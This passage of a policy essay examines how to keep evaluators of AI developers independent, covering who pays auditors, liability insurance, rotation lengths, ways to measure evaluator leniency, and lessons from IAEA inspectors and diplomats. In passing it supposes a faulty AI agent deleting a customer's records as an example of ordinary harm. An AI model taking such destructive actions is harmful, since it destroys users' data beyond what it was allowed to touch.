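AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished, argues that the basic arrangement is flawed. Under most such proposals, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Some of these proposals are now bills or laws:

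- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a developer in court without fully protecting it.
- California's SB 813 would have protected developers who met an accredited private body's standards, but it failed this session.

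The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a company's risk has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to send strict evaluators. An evaluator hired by the developer has less reason to be strict, because a harsh report may lose it the next contract, while a lenient one may never have consequences.

The Gujarat experiment supports the essay's criticism, although it changed several rules besides who chose and paid the auditors. It is less clear that insurance would work as well. An insurer can lose no more than it owns, so it has little reason to care whether a disaster costs twice that amount or a hundred times that amount. Insurers also have few past claims to help them estimate the risk of a catastrophe. They would probably be better at judging ordinary harms, such as a faulty AI agent deleting a customer's records.

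Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but, besides rules on careers and money, they propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit similar to the one that oversees the firms auditing American public companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the nonprofit could take away an auditor's accreditation. This would give auditors something to lose by being too lenient, which they mostly lack today.

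Ball is listed as an author of the paper, so the two sides may be closer than they appear, although the paper says its authors need not agree with everything in it. The list also includes staff from METR, Apollo Research and the Institute for Law and AI. Evaluators are therefore helping to write the rules for their own independence. This is hard to avoid with so few experts, but it is a good reason to want people from outside the field on any body that oversees the evaluators.

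METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but Anthropic still chose METR. An outside body could instead assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all the companies contribute to. The list would need at least a few qualified organisations for each kind of work, or companies would know in advance who would evaluate them.

### How long an evaluator should stay

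A limit on how long evaluators can stay would affect AI companies differently from nuclear plants, because AI companies' systems change much faster. Suppose a company hosts six evaluators at once, and each needs two to four months to learn its systems. Suppose also that, because the systems change, evaluators who stay spend half that time relearning them in each later year. These figures are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

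In the table, the first number in each range is for a learning time of four months and the second is for two months. The third column adds the assumption that evaluators become too lenient after a year with one host.

| Length of stay | Share of stay when fully up to speed | Share when up to speed and still strict | New evaluators needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 33–67% | 33–67% | 12 |
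| One year | 67–83% | 67–83% | 6 |
| Three years | 78–89% | 22–28% | 2 |

Extending a stay from six months to a year raises the share of useful time by 17 to 33 percentage points. Extending it from one year to three adds only 6 to 11 points. If the systems changed so much that evaluators had to relearn everything each year, the share would be no higher for a three-year stay than for a one-year stay.

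Six-month stays would also be hard to staff. Gyges puts METR's total staff at about 35, so the 12 new evaluators needed each year for one company would equal about a third of the organisation. One-year stays look like the best choice if evaluators become lenient after about a year. If they don't, three-year stays are slightly better and need far fewer people, which could be reason enough to choose them while experts are scarce. If evaluators' attention fades within weeks, none of these limits would prevent it, and regular visits by colleagues would help more.

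A company could also replace the whole evaluation organisation instead of individual evaluators. If a new organisation took over every year, nobody on the team would be up to speed for the first two to four months. Replacing two of the six evaluators every four months would keep at least four up to speed at all times.

But replacing individual observers leaves their managers in charge, and those managers still need the host's goodwill. Sending different METR staff to OpenAI, for example, would not have relieved the pressure that METR described. Replacing the whole organisation might relieve it, but only if the host does not choose the replacement. Otherwise, every organisation would have a reason to earn a reputation for being easy to work with, as the audit firms did in Gujarat.

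Both individuals and organisations could rotate, individuals after a year and organisations after three. The handover between organisations would then leave the team without anyone up to speed for about 6–11% of the time, and a few months of overlap could remove most of that gap. Requiring the outgoing organisation to hand over its notes and unresolved concerns would also help, since the new one might otherwise depend on the host to explain what its predecessor had found.

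Companies may object to evaluators moving straight from their offices to a competitor's. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator can take a job with a competitor, and a company could reasonably want the same before an evaluator starts evaluating a competitor. If evaluators on one-year stays had to wait six months between companies, a team of six would need nine people. Those waiting could review their colleagues' findings, which someone should be doing anyway.

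### What the first placements could measure

METR and Apollo Research could start collecting evidence now, most simply by recording each finding's date, its severity and how long the evaluator who made it had been at the company. A fall in findings alone would not prove leniency, but it would be a warning sign if newcomers to the team kept finding serious faults in systems that longer-serving colleagues had already examined.

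Small teams in the first placements will probably produce too few findings to detect a small change this way, though they could reveal a large one. If findings are independent, researchers would need about 650 from early in evaluators' stays and 550 from later to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% fall, roughly the size of the effect in restaurants. To detect a 50% fall, they would need only about 50 early findings and 25 later ones.

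Blind second reviews would get more information from each finding. An evaluator who had never worked at the company would rate the same evidence without seeing the resident evaluator's rating or knowing how long the resident had been there. If residents' ratings became steadily milder than the second reviewers' over several months, familiarity would be a likely explanation. The second reviewer would need to see the unredacted evidence, so the company would have to agree in advance.

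Second reviewers can judge only the evidence the first evaluator collected, so they would not notice a problem the evaluator never looked into. A few people at the company could plant harmless faults, such as a gap in a test copy of its monitoring system, without telling the evaluators where the faults were. Researchers could then see whether evaluators found fewer faults the longer they stayed. This would measure attention better than it measures leniency, since an evaluator who finds a planted fault has little reason to hide it.

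Evaluators should also keep every draft, unlike the OCC's bank examiners. Both versions of METR's May review set a good example by including an appendix that explains how they differ. If evaluators did this for every report, and noted which changes followed comments from the host, researchers could see whether the host's comments softened reports more as the relationship grew longer.

Finally, evaluation organisations could publish where their staff go next. Researchers could then compare the earlier findings of evaluators who later joined the host with those of colleagues who worked there at the same time but did not join. With six people in each team, collecting enough cases would take several years and several companies. Keeping the records from the start would be much easier than reconstructing them after people have left.

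## Would observers sent by another government be different?

METR's staff depend on AI companies for access, and some may one day want to work for them. An observer from a foreign government would have a career at home, and the host might be in a rival country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would create such posts. The draft would ban the development of AI capable of destroying humanity. It suggests that the US and China could provide embedded auditors for high-risk organisations, such as former AI research organisations and projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research. The article on these auditors has no rule on how long they would stay.

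No such posts appear to exist yet, so we can only infer from other jobs whether the people in them would come to identify with their hosts. Diplomats offer some evidence, as do the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

### Loyalty to home and dependence on the host

Foreign observers might stay detached because their own government would pay and promote them, and colleagues at home would question them when they returned. The host would probably suspect them of spying, and escorts and locked doors would remind them every day that they were outsiders. A resident nuclear inspector in a small American town, by contrast, can forget for a while about being a federal official.

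Inspectors can stay loyal to their own country even after years of working for an international body. Roger Richter, an American, joined the IAEA as an inspector in 1978. The agency's statute forbids its staff to take instructions from outside or disclose confidential information. But when Richter became worried about Iraq's Osirak reactor, he wrote privately to the US mission to the IAEA. About a year later, in June 1981, Israel bombed the reactor. Richter gave up a newly extended contract to testify before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1981).

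A former IAEA inspector from Iraq went much further in serving his own country. According to testimony in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, he became an Iraqi official and used his experience to help outwit the agency. Neither case shows how years of living beside a host would affect an observer, but both suggest that an oath to an international agency doesn't replace loyalty to a government.

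A host's suspicion might not keep observers detached. If observers can speak freely only to a few liaison staff, those people may become their main company and their main source of explanations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors might see enough to rule out an unauthorised training run without learning exactly what tasks a developer is performing. This would protect trade secrets, but observers would need someone to explain the parts of the system they couldn't see.

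Observers would also share a profession with their hosts. An AI researcher posted abroad might have more in common with the host's engineers than with the officials who read the reports. The researcher might also admire the laboratory if it does better work than any at home. Coming from another country would do little to prevent that respect.

Some observers might keep quiet about a minor violation because they believe that the agreement prevents a catastrophe and that reporting the violation would give one side an excuse to leave. The worry would be reasonable, because a host government can end access. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that Iran had kept the IAEA out of the bombed sites since the attacks of June 2025. An observer who stays silent for this reason has not identified with the host, but the home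 government still does not learn of the violation.

This matters more when the job requires more judgement. The draft agreement would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation, so an observer's sympathy could have little effect on the finding once the amount used is known. But the agreement would also send auditors to projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research. Deciding what such a project is really for takes a lot of judgement, and the people best able to explain it would be the ones running it.

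### Rotation at the IAEA and in foreign ministries

IAEA inspectors may have less opportunity than NRC residents to grow attached to one host. In his last two years at the agency, Richter worked from Vienna and inspected sites in at least eight countries. He told the senators that inspectors could visit Osirak only three times a year. A reply printed with the hearing, apparently written by US officials, put the limit at 50 person-days a year. Even an inspector who worked all 50 days would have spent only about a quarter as much time there as an NRC resident spends at a plant.

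The IAEA has a time limit, but it serves a different purpose from the NRC's. Most professional staff must leave the agency after seven years, according to *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019) from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. This restricts how long people work for the IAEA, not how long they deal with one country. The agency formally adopted the limit after the International Labour Organization found in several cases that repeated contract extensions had led staff to expect more. For years the IAEA exempted inspectors because they were expensive to train and it wanted to keep their knowledge.

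VCDNP warns that applying the limit to inspectors could make them less independent of national interests. This is probably because inspectors who must leave need another job, and their own governments are likely employers. VCDNP suggests moving inspectors within the agency instead, which would avoid this problem.

Diplomats are a better example of long residence. Their colleagues call it "localitis" or "clientitis" when an envoy starts to argue the host country's case. The State Department has mostly given other reasons for moving its staff every few years, though people often assume that foreign ministries do this to prevent localitis. *Tours of Duty in the Foreign Service* (Rood, 1966) describes a working group that wanted diplomats to stay longer, because they became more useful as they learned the job, the community and the language. Rood's reasons for moving them included health, hardship,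 promotion and urgent vacancies elsewhere. He mentioned the danger of "losing perspective through protracted residence in one country" only briefly, when explaining why most officers liked tours of three or four years.

The department's current explanation is similar. New diplomats typically spend two years in each of their first two overseas posts, and the State Department's *About Foreign Service Assignments* describes the purpose as varied experience and better language skills. Concern about clientitis may still influence postings, but neither document treats it as a main reason for them.

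Rood found that senior and mid-career diplomats who left overseas posts in 1965 had stayed an average of 34.3 months. This was only 1.5 months longer than in 1960, although the department had been trying to lengthen tours. About half had left before their assigned tours ended. As with nuclear residents, most moves therefore had little to do with a maximum stay.

Rood estimated that an officer could lose up to two months of work in each transfer, including a month away from the office. That is about 6% of a three-year tour, or 17% of a one-year tour. The estimate includes only the disruption around the move, and leaves out the loss of the officer's contacts and local knowledge. Rood's figures are for the length of tours and the work lost to transfers, and do not show whether diplomats' judgement changed as they stayed longer.

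Regular trips home, which diplomats already make, could help AI observers too. A diplomat on a four-year tour normally goes home on leave after two years and then returns to the same post. A government could bring its AI observers home much more often, perhaps for two weeks every six months, to work with colleagues who know the subject but not the host. These trips would take about 8% of the observers' time and would renew their ties to home without wasting what they had learned.

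### A host that can refuse inspectors

Unlike the NRC, the IAEA needs the host country's consent for each inspector. Under the standard rules quoted in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the agency proposes each inspector to the country, which has 30 days to say whether it accepts. The country may also have its own people accompany the inspectors.

Few countries would admit inspectors if they could not refuse a suspected spy. The US officials who replied to Richter said this right of refusal had been important in getting countries to accept safeguards, and that the agreements guarded against its excessive use. But the right also lets a host choose who inspects it. Richter told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had worked in Iraq since 1976. He argued that an inspector would have to consider how a bad report might affect relations between Iraq and the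 inspector's own country.

Richter did not identify any inspector who went easy on Iraq. As an American, he could not have inspected there himself, so he was partly guessing at how his colleagues thought. The officials replied that IAEA inspectors were motivated and came from enough different countries to make collusion extremely unlikely. That may have been true of the agency as a whole, but it was a poor answer about Iraq, where the inspectors came from two countries, both in the Soviet bloc. Stricter inspectors might not have found much more, because by Richter's account they could check only the material that Iraq had declared.

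Iran provides clearer evidence that a host may remove people after an unwelcome report. In January 2010 IAEA inspectors learned of research in Iran on producing uranium metal, and when they returned in April the equipment was gone. The agency reported this in May, and in June Iran barred two inspectors. Iran blamed "false and wrong statements" in the May report (Arms Control Today, *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report*). It also accused the two of disclosing information too early and asked for two replacements (Al Bawaba, *Iran bans two IAEA inspectors*, 2010). The agency stood by the report and said it had full confidence in the inspectors' impartiality (IAEA, *Inspectors in Iran*, 2010).

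Both inspectors knew Iran's sensitive facilities well. The IAEA complained that Iran repeatedly objected to inspectors with experience of its nuclear fuel cycle, according to UN News' *Barring of inspectors hampers Iran nuclear probe, says top UN official*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran later removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, condemned the decision but acknowledged that the rules formally permitted it. A host with this power can force inspectors to rotate out whenever they start to know its facilities too well.

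A veto can make a team more lenient even if no individual inspector becomes more lenient. Suppose the agency fills vacancies with equal numbers of strict and mild inspectors, and the host removes 20% of the strict ones and 5% of the mild ones each year. Eventually, only 20% of the team will be strict. Rotating out another 20% of all inspectors each year would raise that share to about 38%, provided the host had no say in choosing newcomers. If the host can refuse newcomers too, each rotation gives it another chance to keep strict inspectors out.

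Inspectors who expect this may also soften their reports to keep their posts. Losing a post is a fairly mild threat to an IAEA inspector, who can work in other countries. It could be more serious for an AI observer who has spent years learning one country's language and laboratories. The home government could reduce the risk by guaranteeing the observer an equally good job elsewhere.

In 2017 about a quarter of countries with safeguards agreements had few or no approved inspectors, but not always because they had vetoed them. VCDNP notes that some may not have understood their obligations.

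Under the draft agreement, when one country suspects another of breaking the rules and asks for an inspection, both would have to approve the inspectors. The requesting country could reject people it considered too friendly to the host, and the host could reject people it considered hostile. This should produce fairer teams than giving only the host a veto, but two suspicious governments might struggle to agree on anyone with enough experience. They would need to agree on a list of names in advance, because the host would have only 24 hours to grant access.

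### Hostility and bias towards home

The NRC also counts hostility as a failure of objectivity. It could be a bigger danger with foreign observers, who might arrive expecting to find cheating. VCDNP mentions a few IAEA inspectors who behaved combatively, and others who did not know a site's safety rules or the legal limits on their work. A host could easily mistake this kind of ignorance for hostility.

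Hostile observers can also make true reports less believable by raising more false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a laboratory is breaking an agreement, and an observer would report a real violation 90% of the time. Nuclear Policy 101 says the IAEA's glossary recommends a false alarm rate of 5% in innocent cases. At that rate, there is about a 49% chance that an alarm is real. If a hostile observer raises false alarms in 30% of innocent cases, the chance falls to about 14%. Other governments would then have good reason to ignore the observer, even when the laboratory was cheating.

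Bias towards the home government can make an observer hostile or lenient, depending on what that government wants. A government that wants to leave an agreement might welcome exaggerated reports, while one that needs the host's help with something else might prefer silence. Richter feared leniency of this kind in Iraq. A lenient observer could look just like one who had come to identify with the host, but replacing the observer would not help, because the successor would work for the same government.

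| Cause of the bias | Likely effect of replacing the observer | What might work better |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for the host that grows over time | Reduces it, but loses knowledge | Frequent periods at home and checks by colleagues |
| The host's power to refuse strict observers | Little, if the host can also refuse the successor | A limit on refusals and public reasons for each one |
| A quarrel with the host's staff | Probably ends it | Better training |
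| Rivalry between the two countries | Little, since the successor may share it | Colleagues from other countries |
| Loyalty to the home government | Little, and possibly harmful if the observer soon needs a new job there | Giving the same evidence to people outside that government |

These remedies are mostly inference, though some published proposals are similar. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nuclear safeguards agreements limit favouritism between countries by emphasising "objective methods". Counting chips or measuring computation would fit this approach, but judging a research project's purpose would be much harder to standardise.

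The draft agreement would also have the US and China each run a separate verification effort, using their intelligence services and all the information the treaty's technical body collects. American analysts could then notice if an American auditor in China kept reporting less than other evidence suggested. They would be less likely to notice a bias towards the US, because they would probably share it. A mixed team would be a better check on that bias. For example, an American and an auditor from a third country could examine the same project and report separately. The third country would need to be independent of both the US and China, which may be difficult to arrange when those two lead the field.
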